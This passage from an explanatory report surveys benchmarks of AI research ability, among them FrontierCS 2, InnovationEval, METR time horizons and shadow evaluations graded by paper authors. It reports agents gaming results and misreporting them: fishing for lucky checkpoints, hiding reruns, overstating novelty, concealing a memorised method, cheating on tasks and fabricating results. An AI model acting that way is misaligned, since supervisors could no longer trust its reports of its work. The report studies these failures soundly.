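In October 2026, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to many more papers and much newer models. Its 48 tasks come from 13 domains of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics, and all but one are based on a paper. Nine are in machine learning and six in the systems that run it, so the overall result is more about computer science than AI R&D.

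The standard is also higher than in ResearchGym, because a run passes only if it beats the deleted code. Beating only the baselines earns no credit.

One of the tasks concerns a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates each part of a video to the other parts. The method saves time by estimating most of this calculation and doing it exactly only where the estimate would be least accurate. Mang and colleagues deleted the routines for this but left the rest of the program, including the calls to them. The agent has to write the missing routines, and it may edit only the files that contained them.

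The agent has five hours and can submit a patch (a set of changes to the code) at any point. A separate program, the judge, runs the patch on a development suite and returns a score and the number of workloads that met each threshold. The judge also holds the authors' code, the scoring program and a final suite with workloads the agent never sees, such as ones with different random seeds or input graphs. The agent works in its own sandbox and can't read any of these. At the end, the agent names one patch as final, and the judge runs only that patch on the final suite. Mang and colleagues don't pick the best patch for the agent because they consider the choice part of a researcher's work.

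To pass, the patch has to meet the threshold for every metric on every held-out workload. In the video task, it must take at least 4% less time than the authors' code on every clip and keep three measures of image quality within narrow bands around the authors' results.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed, so the other 11 agents together solved only four that Opus 5.5 did not. Chance alone could easily move the 58% by seven points in either direction. Because each agent tried each task only once, the figure describes typical runs and should be compared with ResearchGym's one success in 15, not with the best of three.

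The rise from one run in 15 to 28 in 48, against a higher standard, is too large to be luck. Better models are probably the main reason, but the tasks also differ in ways that help the agent. In FrontierCS 2, the names of the deleted functions are still in the code, so the agent can see where the contribution belongs and roughly what form it took. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked that no hint of the method remained in their tasks. Many FrontierCS 2 tasks also reward a faster program, and on most of those the agent can have up to 100 patches scored. On several of the machine learning tasks it can have only three scored, which is closer to how a researcher works when each experiment takes hours.

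Solutions that pass can also differ greatly in quality. One task is to look up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which entry it was. In the published version, each reply carries a long list of values, most of which the user doesn't need. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. No other passing run shrank the lookup by nearly as much, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher for a much smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues found the checksum idea only by reading the patches.

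They found the opposite problem in a task about deciding which data packet a network device should send next. Opus 5.5's circuit was the fastest and scored highest, but it was among the largest and couldn't handle queues as big as the original was built for. The original's designers had planned for a wider range of uses than the test measured, and REE's experts may have done the same.

Some failed attempts, however, contain good research. In the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the paper's on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation. It also corrected a bias that remained in the paper's version. It failed because image quality did not meet the threshold on two clips, though a reviewer might have judged it more generously.

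### InnovationEval: rediscovering one training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can discover a new machine learning technique by itself, from the first idea to the final analysis. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "not yet".

The design differs from the other two. It has used only one paper so far, and the agent must develop a new method from a strong baseline rather than fill a marked gap in the code. The agent also has far more computing power. Epoch AI's staff read its work to decide which gains count, so the result depends partly on their judgment.

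The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data did not include the paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours, or 250 times as much as a 12-hour ResearchGym run. They had no internet access. To succeed, an agent had to find a technique of its own that improved on the baseline by as much as SDPO did.

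Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains they considered out of scope, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both agents nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. Both reports also overstated how new and useful the methods were. A supervisor would have to check everything, which would use up much of the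 time the agent was supposed to save.

Inventing something as good as SDPO is well beyond what OpenAI's definition requires of an intern, so the agents' failure to do so is not evidence against the "research intern" label. In another, more relevant Epoch AI experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not reach the paper's score. Getting a published method to work is a common assignment for a junior researcher, and this failure fits the ResearchGym finding that agents struggled even when they had the right idea. However, the experiment covered only one paper, and a difficult one. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

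### Contamination

Contamination is the main threat to these tests because every deleted method is described in a public paper, and usually in public code. A test is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data or the model can find them online. Contamination has already damaged other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data as one reason for abandoning that widely used coding test.

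An agent can look the answer up during the test, or the model can remember it from training. These need different precautions:

| Test | Against looking it up | Against remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Web search limited to material from before October 2024, with 160 addresses blocked | Papers from 2025, probably too recent for the models' training data |
| FrontierCS 2 | No network access | The agent has to beat the published code, so copying it may not be enough |
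| InnovationEval | No internet access | A paper that the two main models had not seen |

Cutting off network access deals with the first problem well. Filtering a web search is less reliable, because a paper's result also appears on project pages, code sites and copies of the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues had to block an average of 32 web addresses for each of the five papers they used. But cutting off access makes the work less realistic, because human researchers read other people's papers all the time.

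Memorization is harder to guard against, because a recent paper is unfamiliar to models only until developers train the next ones. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up InnovationEval, and both showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when it described its method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Without the record of its actions, its score could have looked like a large advance in the ability to invent.

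Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So knowing the answer does not guarantee a good score, but Astra's result shows that it can help a great deal.

FrontierCS 2 is more exposed to the risk that models remember the source papers. One of those papers dates from 2008 and many others are several years old, so the models have probably trained on a large share of them. An agent that remembered the deleted code perfectly would still fail the video task, which requires a speed-up of 4%. But an agent that remembers the method can spend its five hours tuning it, which is much easier than inventing it first. The 58% is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 can build and improve research code, but weaker evidence that it could have made the original contributions. Comparing pass rates on papers from before and after each model's training would help to distinguish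 these two abilities.

Mang and colleagues are also keeping more than 100 further tasks private. This stops developers from training models on the tasks themselves, but it does not help if the answers are in published papers.

Contamination usually raises scores, so failures in these tests are more reliable evidence than successes. The 16 tasks that no agent passed seem even harder if the models have read most of the source papers.

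Evaluators can reduce the risk by replacing the papers regularly. *RECLAIM* describes a benchmark that its makers could rebuild every year from new conference papers. The benchmark includes papers whose authors released no code, so a model is less likely to have trained on a working solution. But each new set of papers may be easier or harder than the last, which makes it difficult to measure progress from year to year. Questions whose answers nobody has published yet would give more complete protection, but they have no finished paper to supply the reference solution.

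## Timing people on the same tasks: the time horizon

A score against a reference solution shows whether an agent did better than somebody's finished work, but not how much work went into it. Scores on different tests also have no common unit, so 58% on FrontierCS 2 can't be compared with 86% on REE. METR addresses both problems by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks it gives to agents and treating their working time as the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model would fail half the time. OpenAI's definition of a research intern uses the same kind of unit, a "few days".

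### How a task gets its length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the tasks, writing custom code for the graphics chip so that an existing tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

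Most of the tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and from a set of single-step tasks that take up to 30 seconds. The seven closest to AI research come from RE-Bench, a collection of difficult research engineering tasks in machine learning.

METR calls the people it times baseliners. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that they earn extra for speed or success, and that an attempt fails if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. For the 2025 paper, baseliners made 558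 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded.

METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours and a third gives up, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up would usually have needed longer than those who finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with failed attempts taken into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

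RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours. An agent succeeds at one if its score reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

For some tasks METR has no human time, either because nobody attempted them or because nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. The 2025 paper used such estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) checked this method on tasks that had both a measured time and an estimate made beforehand. Judging by the measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were only a little more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. So an estimate is nearly as good as timing one person, at least for tasks that people can finish. The check couldn't include tasks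 that everyone failed, for which METR has only estimates.

### From lengths to a horizon

Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. In Kwa and colleagues' data, human time explained about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates, which is the main reason for treating it as a measure of difficulty. METR describes the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

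P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, P(success) is the chance that the model completes it, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If a task's length equals the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

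Take a model with h = 8 hours and β = 0.6. A two-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 2)) = 77%

A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than the eight-hour horizon, and the chance of success falls to 23%. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.6, the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 1.6 hours long.

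A supervisor who can accept one failure in five could therefore give this model tasks of about an hour and a half, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For 99% success, the same curve would allow only tasks of less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

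The baseliners succeeded in only slightly more than half of their own attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so a 50% success rate is a higher standard than it may seem. The conditions differed, since the people had eight hours and the agents had no time limit. Still, a reader who assumes that skilled people always complete these tasks will underrate the models.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have helped only with the tasks that had mixed results.

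The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent that completes a task is typically several times faster than a person. Repeating a task doesn't make it a longer one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

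### From one hour to 27

When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every seven months. With OpenAI's o3 added, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was doubling at almost the same rate.

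"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" examines failed runs by two earlier models to find out what had improved. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of the 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. It caused only two of the 32 failures by o1, a later model, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so an agent that can recover from mistakes will have a longer horizon even if it makes just as many.

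In January 2026 METR revised the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, some of which had been confusing or easy to cheat on. The new suite had 228 tasks, and the number that would take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those 31, so it estimated how long the rest would take.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. A doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

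| Model | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four estimates date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview include it.

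By November 2026 METR had new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check because the two figures come from different tasks, but it also suggests that horizons are doubling much faster than every seven months.

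Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days. Judged by length alone, the best public models can do tasks of the size in OpenAI's definition, though they fail about half of them. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The same update includes tasks that need judgment and that no program can score.

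### Saturation and the cost of timing people

A test is saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, only five tasks in the suite were that long, so one more or one fewer success among them could change the estimate substantially. METR added a note to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

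The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6 in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the model's 12-hour horizon literally, although she works at METR. She called the test nearly saturated and pointed out that people had guessed the lengths of most of the long tasks instead of measuring them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thought the chart might soon be obsolete.

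When there are few long tasks, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed record was strictly better. The occasional failures at easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it fell to 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect, to more than two hours.

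A few RE-Bench tasks had an even larger effect. METR has published 15% of its tasks, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite. Without the published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been seven hours and 11 minutes. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon of most other models by no more than a tenth. Almost all of the difference for Opus 4.6 came from the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 always succeeded on one of the five and had success rates between 0% and 50% on the other four. Opus 4.6 had success rates of 100% on three of those four and 86% on the fourth.

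Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that involve improving a measured result. If so, the jump is better evidence about research ability than about the headline horizon. By early 2026, a model could nearly always match what skilled people achieve in a full working day on small, well-specified problems in machine learning research. But the same few tasks added almost five hours to the headline horizon, which many readers take as a measure of software work in general.

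Making the test harder is expensive because somebody has to time people on the new tasks. To time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would need

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of expert work. The more than 800 human attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. If half of the new attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR might have to pay for up to twice as many hours to get two successful times per task. It would also have to let people work for most of a week, and few professionals with five years of experience can leave their jobs to do that. By comparison, METR usually needs a week or two to test a new model, and it spends much of that time on repairing broken runs and looking for cheating.

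The models also improve while the evaluator is recruiting. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month. A set of fifty 32-hour tasks would then be in the middle of the range it was meant to extend. An estimate can also depend heavily on how METR counts the runs in which a model cheats, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much depends on the analysis

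METR's logistic curve is one of several reasonable choices. When METR fitted other curves to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon. A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks that METR had left out of the fitting. That suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise, and that small differences between two models' 80% horizons mean little.

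Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. Tasks with the longest estimated lengths are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so strong models get credit for completing tasks that are shorter than they look. One correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. As a simpler check, it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, and some models stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly exaggerated lengths can't fully explain the high figures. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions.

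The growth rate is much more stable. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times and tried several variations, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every human time were too long by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between two people, each horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

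Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in the time people need for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. On that assumption, going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian estimated that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. A model that could do three-minute tasks was therefore close to being able to do 30-minute tasks.

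On the revised suite, the GPT-4 versions had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. Much of that growth was across the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in the horizon. The flat stretch does not explain the growth beyond one hour. But Fithian's data include few long tasks, so the relation between time and difficulty is least certain at the task lengths the best models now reach.

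### Objections to the METR graph

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the most widely shared charts in AI. The most common complaint, made in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that its tasks are unlike real work. METR accepts much of this criticism. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

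Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is reasonable evidence that progress on messy work hasn't stalled, but a weaker answer to the complaint about realism, because even the messiest of these tasks had to be clean enough for a program to score. METR later found that success rates fell substantially when it judged an agent's work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

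The horizon also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. We therefore can't infer the horizon for choosing a research question from a 27-hour horizon on software tasks, even if both are growing.

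Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to Naam, the trend implies a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which would put real research horizons at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

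The gap is striking, but Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Two months later, METR's result was at most 27 hours at 50% success, so its 80% horizon must have been shorter, probably by several times. Some of the gap is therefore between METR's tests and other people's extrapolations from them. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and the baseliners would have failed at some of those too. Even so, closing a gap of more than a hundredfold would take a very large correction, and Naam is right that tests with automatic scoring favor clear-cut tasks.

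Another objection is that the result depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six tasks in the original suite took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. Its author suspects that this is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet never succeeded in that range. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at research or ordinary programming. METR in effect replied with its January revision, which added new tasks. The upper end of the margin of error for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate before the revision and 2.3 times afterwards. Within months, much of that improvement had been lost with newer models.

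Critics also question the choice of people timed, because a baseliner sees each task for the first time, while a professional usually works on code they have known for months. Kwa and colleagues tested the difference on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as their time horizons predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take somebody who knew the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The ratio is probably smaller for tasks that start from nothing, because there is less to know in advance.

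METR says its task times reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an established employee's work. This seriously limits comparisons with senior researchers. But research interns are also new to the code they work on, and most have less than five years of experience. An intern would probably need more than 27 hours for a task that takes METR's baseliners 27 hours.

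## Whole research projects graded by experts

METR could time people on its tasks because each came with a way to check the result, but a research question that nobody has answered has no such check. Researchers at the University of Toronto, for example, spent months on AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' test results. These models can become less accurate without warning when the patients change, and the researchers wanted a program that would detect this before anyone knew the correct answers. A good paper on the question might present a working detector, prove that a certain kind of detector can't work, or show that the usual tests of detectors are misleading, and no single score would rank all three.

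An expert in the field therefore has to set the standard. Some evaluators have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. Others have asked researchers who studied the same question to grade the agent's answer, or had experts list in advance what a good answer must contain.

### AI-written papers at conferences

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have a lower bar than their host conferences. But in the same year ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from Intology, for its main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

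Chance plays a large part in such decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in 2014 and 2021. In each, two committees reviewed the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure follows from the first. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, then only the first committee accepted about 12 of those, which is about half of the papers it accepted.

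A developer can improve its odds of getting a paper accepted by submitting many, just as repeated attempts raise the best score on a benchmark. If ten weak papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one is accepted. AI-written papers are cheap to produce, and developers don't have to report rejections.

Reviewers also have only a few hours and work mainly from the text, so they can fail to notice when a paper reports results that the agent never obtained. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of AI-written research in which about 80% of the coding agents' tasks ended in fabricated or invalid results. An accepted paper shows that a system, with some human help, once produced work that reviewers found good enough, but not how often the system can do that or whether the finding is true.

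### Shadow evaluations: the authors grade the agent

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. They are hard to fool because they have spent months on the question. Their answer is not yet public, so contamination isn't a concern.

A Princeton-led team ran the first two shadow evaluations in the summer of 2026, using papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was the Toronto paper on detecting when a model has become unreliable. The other, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

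The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, its own virtual machine and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agent could request reviews of its drafts from a copy of the model, which was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, or from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers stepped in three times: to repair a fault in the scaffold, to add a sixth day to the original five, and to ask the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable.

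The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

An overall score of 4 would have meant a borderline acceptance. Beforehand, twelve colleagues had estimated the chance of reaching that score, and their median estimate was 30%.

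David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called its methods "bizarre". The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of cheerful vocabulary. A model could do well on this measure just by picking up the words. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected to its main claim, that no signal from inside the prediction model could help. The agent had based this on trying a few such signals and finding that none helped. Nguyen found one respectable result, a simpler detector that beat two published ones on artificial data. On real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5.

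The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble. Nine of the colleagues had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither did. Both graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early attempts. Africa found one result significantly surprising. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

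### How the two projects failed

The researchers read the full records of both runs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about what makes a paper publishable. Both agents relied on small datasets that they had generated or picked by hand. The copy of the model that reviewed the drafts flagged this problem. It also flagged that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that every statistic would fail. But it listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them no special weight.

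The agents were also uncreative in responding to criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but dull, where a person might have redesigned the weak experiment or reframed the question. Africa wrote in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

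Neither agent could abandon a failing project and start again. The one working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but it decided to argue that no such detector could exist and never tried a seventh. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have encouraged a negative result.

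Both agents used their time and money badly, although they could check what remained at any moment. The one working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished with almost two thirds of its model credits unspent. The researchers suspect that models have learned from human writing how long research takes people, and don't account for being able to revise a whole paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

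Finally, the agents acknowledged their instructions early on but later lost track of them. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its single paid credit for the best of the reviewing tools.

These last two failures are the most relevant to the "research intern" label. Supervisors expect an intern to remember a page limit and to say when there is time left over, though few expect one to write a NeurIPS paper in six days.

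### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether OpenClaw had held the model back, the researchers gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models, with the same time and money. They also added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a fresh review of its draft.

The new agent kept working until it had spent the whole $3,000, which took just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. But it improved on the first attempt in one important way, because the agent found and used a dataset in which the change over time was real.

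So the budget failure persisted with a different model and scaffold, though it looked different. This is good evidence that the problem isn't specific to OpenClaw, but it comes from one run, and the researchers put less effort into adapting this scaffold than the first.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The sample is very small, with five runs, including two early trials and the repeat, on two papers from one kind of empirical research. The researchers reply that the same failures appeared every time. They present the method as a complement to benchmarks and plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both behind the best models of December 2026. Fable 5 was already available when the study came out, but Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, so its score on any test in this area calls for caution.

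The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa's review contains an aside, marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, which an outside reviewer could not have complained about. But the AI reviewers had no stake in the original papers and found many of the same faults. The researchers have also released the reviews and whatever records they could so that other experts can check. Bias could more easily explain the difference between a 2 and a 3 than the difference between a 2 and an acceptance.

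The fault in OpenClaw also crashed the agent's session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time. The researchers doubt that the crashes mattered, since the two papers failed in the same ways. The run with more crashes did score one point lower, but a difference that small between papers on different subjects is weak evidence. When the researchers asked their colleagues in advance whether a better scaffold could have fixed a failure, eight of the twelve answered "maybe" and three answered "yes".

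The agents also had only six days, while the original authors had months. The researchers respond that neither agent used up its budget, that each had to answer only one question from a larger paper, and that the graders criticized the choice of experiments rather than the number. The researchers expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. That doubt may have influenced how they described the failures. They see a lack of creativity, while some of their coauthors see faulty logic or an agent locked into its first belief.

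### Into the Unknown: the expert's standard as a rubric

Grading by authors takes days of an expert's time for each paper. If the expert writes down the standard beforehand, a program can apply it to any number of papers. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for ways to follow up their own papers. They collected 15 directions that nobody had yet pursued and that the scientists thought worth publishing. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and machine learning for science, so the results concern computational research in general more than AI R&D.

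In some directions, the agent has to find a better method, such as a way to reconstruct an unknown function from fewer measurements. About half of the directions have no single number to improve. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise makes a quantum computing method's output useless, so it must decide which experiment would answer the question.

Claude Opus 5 expanded each scientist's few sentences into a detailed task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then corrected with 112 edits. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the new method must match the older methods' best accuracy on at least four of the five, using no more than half as many measurements on each. The agents can read all the conditions in the task description, so they can't fail because of an unstated expectation.

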